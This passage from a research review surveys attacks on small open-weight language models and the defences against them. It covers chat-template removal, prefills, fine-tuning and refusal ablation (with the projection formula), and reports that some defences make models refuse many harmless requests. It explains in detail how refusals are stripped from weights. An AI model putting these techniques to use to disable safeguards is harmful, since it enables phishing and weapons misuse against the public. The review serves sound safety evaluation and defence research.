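Wang and colleagues tested four defences that work on the prompt and one, R2D2, that changes the model:

| Defence | Effect on attack success | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Close to zero for GCG; almost no change for PAIR and PAP | 563 MB |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Roughly halved for most attacks; only 2% lower for SimpleAdaptive | 2,886 MB |
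| Retokenisation | Down to about 20% for most attacks | 8 MB |
| Self-Reminder | At most 16% lower | none |
| R2D2 | Down from 58% to 10% on average in three models | none |

The perplexity filter rejects prompts containing a stretch of text to which a small language model assigns very low probability. This catches gibberish suffixes but not fluent rewording. It also lets through all plain harmful requests, because the researchers set the threshold high enough to allow them. Llama Guard 3-1B, a safety classifier with about 1 billion parameters, takes more memory than Llama 3.2 1B, a model it might protect. Running both on a phone could double the memory the app needs.

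Retokenisation splits words into unusual pieces before the model processes them, which breaks up the patterns an attack depends on. It can also stop the model from understanding the request. For example, MobiLlama 1B misread a question about identity theft and gave an irrelevant, harmless answer. Legitimate users would presumably have the same problem.

Self-Reminder surrounds the request with instructions to behave responsibly. It helped most in the models that were already fairly safe. In the weaker families it made little difference, and MobileLLaMA's attack success rate rose slightly. A reminder seems to work only if training has given the model a habit of refusing that the reminder can trigger.

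R2D2 is a form of adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly generate successful attacks and train the model to refuse them. Wang and colleagues trained three weak models against SimpleAdaptive, and its success rate fell to zero. Similar attacks also mostly stopped working, but the models resisted other styles of attack less well. PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, and Crescendo succeeded about as often as before.

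Yi and colleagues got much better results from filtering. When Llama Guard 3-8B screened prompts for four small models, GCG never succeeded and DeepInception succeeded at most 2% of the time. However, the same classifier also judged the answers, so an attack could count as successful only if the classifier passed the prompt and then flagged the answer as harmful. The filter is also at least twice the size of any model it protected.

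How much these defenses help depends on the attacker. A company that builds a small model into a phone app can filter every message, which protects against a hostile user who stays inside the app and perhaps against a jailbreak hidden in a web page or document. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants a phishing email can leave out both the filter and the reminder. Adversarial training is part of the weights they download, but they can still prefill the answer or alter the weights, and these tests included neither attack.

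### When the chat template is missing

Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse within a particular arrangement of marker tokens, and some models refuse much less often when the markers are gone. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent the 520 AdvBench requests to four open-weight models with and without the markers. They also tried a short affirmative prefill. A judge model rated these shares of the answers as harmful:

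| Model | Normal template | All markers removed | Affirmative prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4% | 40% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 56% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 50% | 84% |

Removing the markers was less effective than a prefill, but it still raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from zero to 50% without any text encouraging it to comply. This is probably because text without markers looks less like a conversation and more like an ordinary document, so the model continues it as a base model would.

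Using another model's template had less effect in most cases. When Jiang and colleagues put requests into OpenAI's format, Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers stayed below 1%, and Mistral's fell from 23% to 9%. For these two models, any recognisable conversation format seems to be enough to trigger refusals. Vicuna, however, gave 38% harmful answers in OpenAI's format, almost as many as with no markers at all.

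Budathoki and colleagues found similar differences among newer and smaller models. These are the HarmBench success rates for the original safety-tuned versions, before any distillation:

| Model | Normal template | Role markers removed | All markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% | 49% | 32% |

Gemma 2 2B depended very little on the template, while Llama 3.2 3B complied about three times as often without it. Qwen2.5 3B did worst when only the role markers were missing, so a damaged template can be worse than none. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that adding a single character can break a model's refusals, and suggested that training on very specific template formats may be the cause.

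Removing the markers on purpose requires about the same access as a prefill, but a developer who writes the template by hand can also leave one out by accident. The resulting app may refuse far less often than the model did in its published safety tests.

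## Removing refusal by changing the weights

Anyone who can prefill a downloaded model's answer can also alter the model itself. Tampering means changing the weights or internal activations so that the model stops refusing, and small models have little protection against it. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. All 21, including five that other researchers had hardened against attack, became highly compliant with harmful requests.

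The ability to remove refusal by changing the weights limits what prefill resistance can achieve. Suppose prefills work on only 5% of harmful requests to a model, but an altered copy complies with 90%. Someone with the weights can use the altered copy instead. Only one person has to make it, and everyone else can download it as easily as the original. Prefill resistance is more useful on a hosted service that accepts prefills, because customers there can't change the weights.

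### Fine-tuning

To remove refusals by fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model on examples in which harmful requests get helpful answers, which reverses safety tuning. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so it needs less memory.

Fine-tuning on very little data can remove much of a model's refusal behavior. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 51 harmful examples. The model then complied with 73% of questions about biological weapons, up from almost none.

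Training on harmless data weakened refusal about as much. Fifty examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, raised the same model's compliance to 74%, and 1,000 such examples raised it to 86%. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.2 1B, where compliance was 34% and 26%. The researchers did not establish why, but the result fits the distillation experiments in which harmless training examples weakened refusal. A company that adapts a small model for customer service could accidentally remove much of its safety tuning.

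### Refusal ablation

Refusal ablation needs no training. Researchers average the model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference points in a particular direction in the space of possible activations. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the activations at some token, ablation replaces x with

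```
x' = x − (x · r) r
```

This removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with two activations per token, if x is (3, 2) and r is (1, 0), then x' is (0, 2). A user can apply the change while the model runs or build it into the weights permanently, which hobbyists call "abliteration".

The method comes from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction largely controlled refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removal alone might stop refusals by breaking something in the model, but because adding the direction also caused refusals, it is probably part of how the models refuse.

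Later work has found that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging and found regions in which every direction controls refusal. Some directions also worked independently, so removing one did not affect another. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) describes refusal as several closely related directions.

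In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Removing any one of them undid at most 39% of Llama 3 8B's refusals across a mixed set of requests, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together undid 70%. The figures for Gemma 2 9B were 14% and 81%. In another test, however, removing only the direction for general safety refusals eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, which is hard to reconcile with the low single-direction figures.

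These corrections matter little to someone who only wants to stop a model from refusing, because the different kinds of refusal have enough in common that removing one well-chosen direction eliminates most of them. They matter more to a developer, because protecting only one direction would leave others exposed.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) cites 2025 experiments that found a separate direction for each and showed that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. Kwon's measurements under prefill also support this.

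Ablation usually has little effect on a model's general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports changes of at most 2.1 percentage points on MMLU in six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. However, Wollschläger and colleagues found that standard ablation lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Ablating their optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

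*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are not consistently harder to ablate. Refusal rates after ablation varied so much across repeated runs on the same small models that a gap of less than about 26 percentage points between two models could be due to chance.

### Twenty-one models under attack

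Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of tampering, none of which was refusal ablation. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, either plain, translated into French or combined with jailbreak wording. Two fine-tune it on harmless passages from books, to imitate accidental damage. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises numerical inputs that don't correspond to any real text.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers discarded any that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they chose the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. The ninth attack needed seven or eight times as much computing, so they ran it with a single published configuration.

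The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. A score is not a success rate, but its components show what it means. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of requests, and its answers scored 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness:

```
(1 − 0.10) × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 = 0.85
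```

So it answered nearly everything, in detail.

The worst case is the highest result from more than 300 runs per model, so it assumes an attacker who can make many attempts, and it includes some luck. Luck can't explain much of it, though, because most of the attacks did almost as well as the best one. Fine-tuning with one type of jailbreak wording was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but plain LoRA fine-tuning averaged 0.81.

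The five hardened models are all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model, but made no real difference against malicious attacks. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, did best and lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model, and rose only to 24% when the researchers gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format. An attacker would have no reason to start from the TAR version while the ordinary one is available.

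ReFAT, another of the five, trains a model against simulated refusal ablation. The benchmark doesn't include that attack, so its results don't show how well ReFAT resists what it was designed to stop.

Some defences work against weaker tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned to this weaker attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no configuration of the two defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82. Booster might therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and screens their data, but it would do little against someone who has the weights.

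### Why lost capability matters

Without the limit on lost capability, the search can pick models that comply with every request but are no longer much use. The fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before fine-tuning.

The limit matters most for the smallest models. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, harmfulness scores rose most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A small model probably has less capacity to spare, so training strong enough to remove its refusals also damages other abilities. The pattern is not smooth, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model between those two did not stand out.

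The limit is also less precise for weak models. The researchers measured MMLU-Pro accuracy on 560 questions. If a small model gets 20% of them right, a 10% relative loss is about 11 fewer correct answers, so a few lucky guesses could decide whether a setting qualifies.

Low scores after tampering can also make a model look safer than it is. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. The two models refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%.

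### What size adds once refusals are gone

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied two rates:

```
effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate
```

Accuracy comes from WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Compliance is the share of open-ended dangerous questions that the model answers. The "safety gap" is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. These are the biology results for ablation, with the products calculated from the published rates:

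| Model | Accuracy before | Compliance, before → after | Capability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 |

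Llama 3.1 405B was too large for their ablation code, but fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples brought it to 0.68.

The gap widens with size in both families, for different reasons. Between Llama 1B and 8B, the capability left after ablation nearly doubles, and more of that increase comes from compliance than from knowledge. Either ablation worked less completely on the smallest Llama, or that model more often failed to produce a usable answer. Above 8B, compliance is close to its maximum, and the rest of the increase comes from knowledge.

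In the Qwen family, much of the widening comes from how the models behaved before modification. Qwen2.5 1.5B already complied with 75% of the biology questions, so there was little refusal to remove. Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74%, and ablation failed on it because no direction removed refusals without disturbing harmless answers. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples lowered its compliance to 51%. A small model can therefore have a narrow safety gap because it was not very safe to begin with.

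The product probably overstates what small models can do. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than writing instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that models may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP. The study has little bearing on phishing, which requires fluent writing more than specialist knowledge.

Fine-tuning damaged the models' writing more than ablation did. A judge model rated their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Llama 3.2 1B's quality score was 0.80 originally, 0.81 after ablation and 0.58 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. For Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 0.93, 0.92 and 0.70, although its accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions had not changed. A limit based only on a multiple-choice test, like the one in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, could miss such damage.

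### Prefilling compared with tampering

Making an altered model takes more skill than prefilling. Fine-tuning requires training data, suitable hardware and some trial and error, and ablation requires access to the model's internals, while a prefill needs only a few lines of code. But using an altered copy that someone else has published takes no more skill than using the original.

Struppek and colleagues compared ablation with prefilling on three large models. They sent each request five times to an ablated copy of the model, without a prefill, and compared the answers with those from the original model with general-purpose prefills. For each request they chose the most helpful answer from each side, favouring longer ones. GPT-5.2 then judged which of the two was clearer, deeper and more complete, comparing each pair in both orders.

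| Model | Ablated copy, success rate | Prefilled original, any-strategy rate | Better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 100% | Prefilled, in 86.9% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | at least 96% | Ablated, in 85.8% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 75% | Ablated, in 92.2% of cases |

The prefills for gpt-oss-120b went into the final answer, after an empty reasoning section. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, prefills tailored to the model raised the prefilled answers' win rate against the ablated copy to 28.5%, so the ablated copy still did better.

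The success rates are close, but the prefilled models had 115 tries at each request and the ablated copies only five. The extra tries also produced more prefilled answers to choose from, which makes the two Qwen results more convincing and the gpt-oss result less so. Quality may also depend on how well the ablation was done. When Struppek and colleagues used an ablated Gemma 3 27B to write prefills, it handled harmful requests but often failed on mathematical ones.

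Nobody has published the same comparison for small models. The trivia scores suggest that an ablated small model writes about as well as the original, but how much quality a small model loses under a prefill is unknown. Even if the prefilled model writes better, the ablated one is more practical for phishing, because the user can ask for a shorter or more urgent email without writing the start of each new answer.

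## Can refusal be made to survive a prefill?

Training can make a small model much more likely to refuse after a prefill, but results vary greatly between models, and the training often makes the model refuse harmless requests too. One method cut the success rate of prefill attacks on Llama-2-7B to below 5%. Another worked well on three of five models but left Llama 3 8B giving harmful answers more than 83% of the time. The strongest published results come from checks that run alongside the model, and anyone with the weights can switch those checks off.

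A defence for a downloaded model therefore has to be in the weights and work when the user supplies only a request and a prefill. Even then, it stops only people who don't alter the weights, since tampering defeated all the hardened models in the previous section.

### Recovery training

Ordinary safety training has almost no examples of answers that start harmfully and turn into refusals, so Qi and colleagues made some. Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal attached directly after them, even if the cut falls mid-sentence. For the phishing request, an example might contain a line and a half of a fake bank notice, followed by a statement that the model can't help.

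They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

```
α × average of −log P(r | x, h_1, ..., h_k)
  + (1 − α) × average of −log P(y | x')
```

The first term raises the probability of the refusal after the harmful opening. The opening doesn't count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to write it. In the second term, x' is a harmless instruction and y is the original model's answer to it. This term helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, giving the harmless examples four times the weight of the safety examples.

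The length of the harmful opening, k, was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random whole number from 1 to 100. If every harmful opening had been the same length, the model might have learned to refuse only at that position.

The training used just 256 safety examples and started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety tuning. These are the attack success rates before and after:

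| Attack | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Ordinary usefulness seemed to drop only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions, so it barely tests how a model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

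The prefill test was also fairly easy. All the prefills were shorter than the longest openings in training, and the test used the same fixed set on both versions of the model, so the attacker did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who tried many kinds of prefill would probably do better.

### Longer prefills and later fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B with much longer prefills. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original refused at most 1.3%. Recovery training had some effect well past the 100 tokens in Qi and colleagues' recipe, but the effect weakened as the prefill got longer. The results for short prefills matter more for phishing.

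Further training easily undoes the effect. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary instructions, its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill fell from about 90% to about 10% within 50 steps. The loss would be easy to miss because the model might still refuse harmful requests sent without a prefill.

Qi and colleagues designed a separate fine-tuning method that limits how far training can shift the model's predictions, with the tightest limits on the first five tokens of an answer. They tested it by training the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations. Standard fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the constrained version raised it only to 3.2% and did nearly as well at summarising. This could help a company that wants to keep a model's usual refusals, but an attacker would use standard fine-tuning instead. The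 method may also do less to preserve recovery training, which works by changing predictions much later in the answer.

### The cost in harmless requests

Recovery training seems to have considerably larger side effects in a later comparison. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested it on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used published recovery-trained versions where these existed and trained the rest themselves. They ran six prompt jailbreaks on each model. Three of these, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, searched for new prompts against the defended model itself, so the attacker did adapt here. The table shows the results before and after recovery training. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

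| Model | Average jailbreak success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

After recovery training, all three models within the 8-billion-parameter limit refused more than half of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The test used only 50 of these prompts, but drops in compliance of 42 to 72 percentage points are too large to be chance. Coalson and Hong were comparing recovery training with their own method, and more careful tuning might have led to fewer of these refusals.

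Gemma 2 9B stayed helpful after recovery training but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order of a request and asks the model to restore it, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. Coalson and Hong found that this attack almost eliminated the model's internal refusal signal. Restoring the signal reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random signal of the same strength left it at 80%. The training had apparently left the model dependent on a single refusal direction that a prompt could still suppress.

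### Circuit breakers and related methods

Recovery training teaches a model which words to write after a harmful opening. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, work on the model's internal activations. According to Coalson and Hong, the method tries to make harmful internal states unusable by steering them towards nonsensical output. In principle this suits prefills well, because the harmful state can arise anywhere in an answer. A model halfway through a fake bank notice would start producing gibberish, which is useless to the attacker, though it isn't a refusal.

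X-Boundary, a later method in the same family, trains a model to shift its activations for harmful text away from where they were while keeping those for harmless text in place. Ma and colleagues tested it on two 8-billion-parameter models with scripted multi-turn jailbreaks, which did not adapt to the defence. X-Boundary raised the share of safe answers from 60% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 46% to 65% in Qwen3 8B.

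The method also had to be adjusted for Qwen, because the training initially had no effect. Qwen's activations are so much larger than Llama's that the goal of keeping activations on harmless text unchanged outweighed the other training goal. After training, both models refused many more of the harmless prompts in XSB, a test of over-refusal. Llama's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 30% to 50%, and Qwen's from 16% to 49%.

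Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the same activations that bring out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, it cut average jailbreak success across the five models to 2.1%. However, Llama 2 7B then answered only 10% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 72%.

Neither comparison tested X-Boundary or latent adversarial training against prefills. The two methods' resistance to prompt jailbreaks is weak evidence that they would also resist prefills, because a model can resist one attack very well and the other very poorly.

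### Fail-closed alignment

Llama 3 8B, trained with Coalson and Hong's own method, is the clearest example. They call the method fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that deny access when a part breaks. Most models have a refusal direction whose removal is enough to stop them refusing. The method tries to build several, each able to produce a refusal when the others are suppressed:

1. Find a direction in the model's activations whose removal stops it from refusing.
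2. Remove that direction, and any found in earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful request during training.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

Step 2 extends the ablation formula from the previous section to several directions at once:

```
x' = x − Q Qᵀ x
```

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. With a single direction, this formula is the same as the earlier one.

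The method worked very well against prompt jailbreaks, including those that adapted to the defended model. The average attack success rate across the five models fell to 1.6%. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests only from 0% to 1%, so the model evidently had other ways to refuse.

Coalson and Hong prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of a standard affirmative answer to each request. The average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely by model. For Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was at most 5.5% at every prefill length. For Llama 3 8B, it was between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though that model had the lowest jailbreak success rate of the five, at 0.5%.

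The way prefill attacks work partly explains this. Prompt jailbreaks tend to weaken the refusal signal, so spare refusal directions help. Kwon's experiments suggest that a prefill works mostly through the model's tendency to continue text, which the spare directions don't directly address. The refusals in the training data also all come at the start of the answer, so the model isn't trained to stop partway through. None of this explains why the two Gemma models and Qwen improved so much. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills specifically.

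DeepRefusal, an earlier method, already combines the two ideas by removing a refusal direction at random during training and including prefilled answers. When Coalson and Hong tested it on prompt jailbreaks, it let through an average of 3.3%, but it made some small models very cautious. Gemma 2 2B answered 34% of the harmless XSTest prompts after DeepRefusal, compared with 88% after fail-closed alignment.

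Fail-closed alignment generally reduced usefulness less than recovery training did. Llama 3 8B still answered 92% of the harmless prompts, but Llama 2 7B fell from 72% to 46% and Gemma 2 9B from 100% to 76%. The training data included 200 other prompts from XSTest, which probably made these results somewhat better than they would be on an unfamiliar test. The prefills were short and were not adapted to the defence, so even the good results for Gemma and Qwen may not hold against more elaborate ones.

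### Checks during generation

Zhang and colleagues developed Any-Depth Alignment, which works without changing the model's weights. They found that the markers that normally open the model's turn bring out its judgement of harm even in the middle of an answer. The software pauses at regular intervals, makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds those markers to the copy. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens, and the software stops the answer if they contain a refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and continues the original answer. The other version generates no extra tokens and applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the markers.

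Both versions did far better than recovery training on Gemma-2-9B. After a 500-token harmful prefill, the first version produced a refusal 79% to 94% of the time and the second at least 99.7% of the time. The classifier also worked almost perfectly on the other open-weight models tested, including Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. It still caught about 90% of attacks on Gemma after the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples.

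The classifier wrongly stopped only 0.4% of answers to XSTest's harmless prompts. That figure covers only the classifier's false alarms, and the underlying Gemma model refused 14% of the prompts by itself. Each check takes about as long as generating one token and needs 2 to 3 MB of memory, so the classifier could suit a phone that has no room for a separate filter model. The prefills were harmful answers from a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to misbehave. None was written to fool the classifier, so a determined attacker might do better.

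Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user who controls the software can disable the checks. The method is therefore useful mainly to companies that run models on their own servers or build them into apps whose users can't easily change the software.

Anyone running the model locally can also delete safety examples from the prompt. These are a few sample exchanges, placed before the user's request, in which the model starts a harmful reply, then breaks off and refuses. The developer hopes that the model will follow the pattern. This needs no training, but the examples take up space in the prompt.

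### A decision before the answer

ShallowDefend, from Ma and colleagues, combines a system prompt with reinforcement learning. The prompt has the model assess what the user really wants and state a decision to comply or refuse before replying. Training then rewards the model when that decision fits whether the conversation is known to be harmful or benign. In another version, a judge model scores the reply instead.

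The version without a judge raised the share of safe answers to multi-turn jailbreaks from 60% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 93% in Qwen3 8B. The attacks were scripted in advance, so they could not adapt to the model's replies. The method also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests on XSB from 30% to 54% in Llama and from 16% to 57% in Qwen.

Ma and colleagues also tested the models with part of their turn already written by someone else. First they filled in the decision to comply. Models that had only the system prompt gave many more harmful answers, but the trained models stayed much safer, so the training had affected the replies as well as the decisions. Next they filled in a decision to refuse, followed by the start of a harmful reply. A few harmful tokens undid most of the protection in the untrained models. The trained Llama held up fairly well against short prefills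 but got steadily worse as the prefills grew longer, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one.

Some of the protection is therefore in the weights, at least in Llama. But the trained models had the system prompt in all these tests, and a user who downloads the model can leave it out. Ma and colleagues designed the defence for attackers who control only the user's messages, and they acknowledge that it fails against an attacker who can prefill as much of the answer as they like.

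### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

All these methods try to stop a model from using an ability it has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from gaining the ability by removing the relevant material from its training data. A prefill can get past a refusal, but it can't supply knowledge the model never learned unless the attacker writes that knowledge in. Switching off run-time checks doesn't supply it either. Someone with the weights could still fine-tune the model on the missing material, but they would have to find it first, and teaching a model a new subject is probably much harder than removing its refusals.

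Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

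Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to security content mixed into general training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of removing this data, it gave the model recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. The model had three attempts to write an exploit that would run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained after the removal, succeeded on 81.0%.

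The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model can still do most of the tasks and does better than its predecessor. One likely reason is that the removal came late. According to Kimi, K3.1 Pro was made by training Kimi K3 further, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Finding vulnerabilities also requires general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved.

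Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data and that the exploit test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The reported figures don't show whether the removal made the model worse at ordinary coding or defensive security work, or whether fine-tuning could restore the lost ability. The test measured how well the model performed when it attempted the task, so it didn't include an attacker who could adapt.

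A prefill gets past this model's refusals almost every time, so the main limit on someone who has the weights is what the model can do. Data removal therefore still matters. The same removal could have a larger or smaller effect on a model small enough to run on a laptop.

The approach suits subjects that depend on specialised material, such as exploit development or dangerous biology. It is much less promising for phishing, because a model that has learned to write an ordinary message from a bank has already learned most of what it needs to write a fake one.

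## Phishing text as a test of what the failures mean

A good phishing email looks like ordinary business writing, so phishing is hard to refuse and hard to keep out of training data. Someone who wants one can often get it without a prefill or jailbreak by leaving the purpose out of the request. In a field test on more than 7,700 university employees, a locally run open-weight model wrote personalised phishing messages, and about 10% of the people who were sent them clicked the link. However, that model had 14 billion parameters, and there is little evidence so far that criminals get much use out of small downloaded models.

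### Three requests for the same email

The same text could serve three people who each ask a model for a notice telling a bank's customers to log in and confirm their contact details. One works for the bank, another trains a company's staff to spot fraud and wants to see who clicks, and the third is a fraudster who wants passwords.

A model can't tell a fraudster from an honest user if the fraudster claims to be a trainer or gives no purpose, because both can send the same request word for word. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for just an "email". They argue that only the sender's intention separates a good phishing email from a legitimate one, so stricter refusals would also block honest users.

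Security trainers need phishing texts. The field test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) took place at a university that routinely sends its own staff fake password-reset emails. A model that refused every request for such emails would be no use to the university's security office for this work.

A company that hosts a model can look for evidence outside the request, such as whether the customer owns the bank's web domain. A model on a laptop has only the text it is given. That text may contain clues, such as a request for a web address that resembles a bank's, but the user can leave those parts out and add them later. In the university experiment, the model wrote a placeholder where the link would go, and the delivery software filled in the address.

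A model's refusal rate on openly malicious requests is a poor guide to how hard it is to get a usable phishing email from it. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) gave each of six large models 40 requests for messages aimed at older people. Some requests were openly malicious, some claimed a research purpose, some claimed that the safety filters were off, and some described the message without mentioning a crime. Claude and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models, which included open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek, complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of these styles.

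It isn't clear that complying with the requests that mention no crime is a failure. One of them asked for a message from a grandchild who urgently needs money, and either a fraudster or a real grandchild might want that.

### Recognising phishing and writing it anyway

Many open-weight models fulfil requests that are recognisably for phishing. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla, 2026) measured how often models recognise such requests and how often they comply. Its dataset has 70,015 requests, about half of them harmless, for websites, emails, text messages and phone scripts. The phishing requests cover about 42 scenarios drawn from reports of real campaigns. Some requests state the malicious purpose openly, while others put it in a plausible context.

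Five open-weight models labelled every request as phishing or harmless by majority vote, and five security experts settled the 2,889 requests on which the models did not reach a consensus. For the generation test, the researchers gave 200 requests per channel to eight models running offline with no outside filter. These models have 7 to 27 billion parameters, and four are small by the limit used here.

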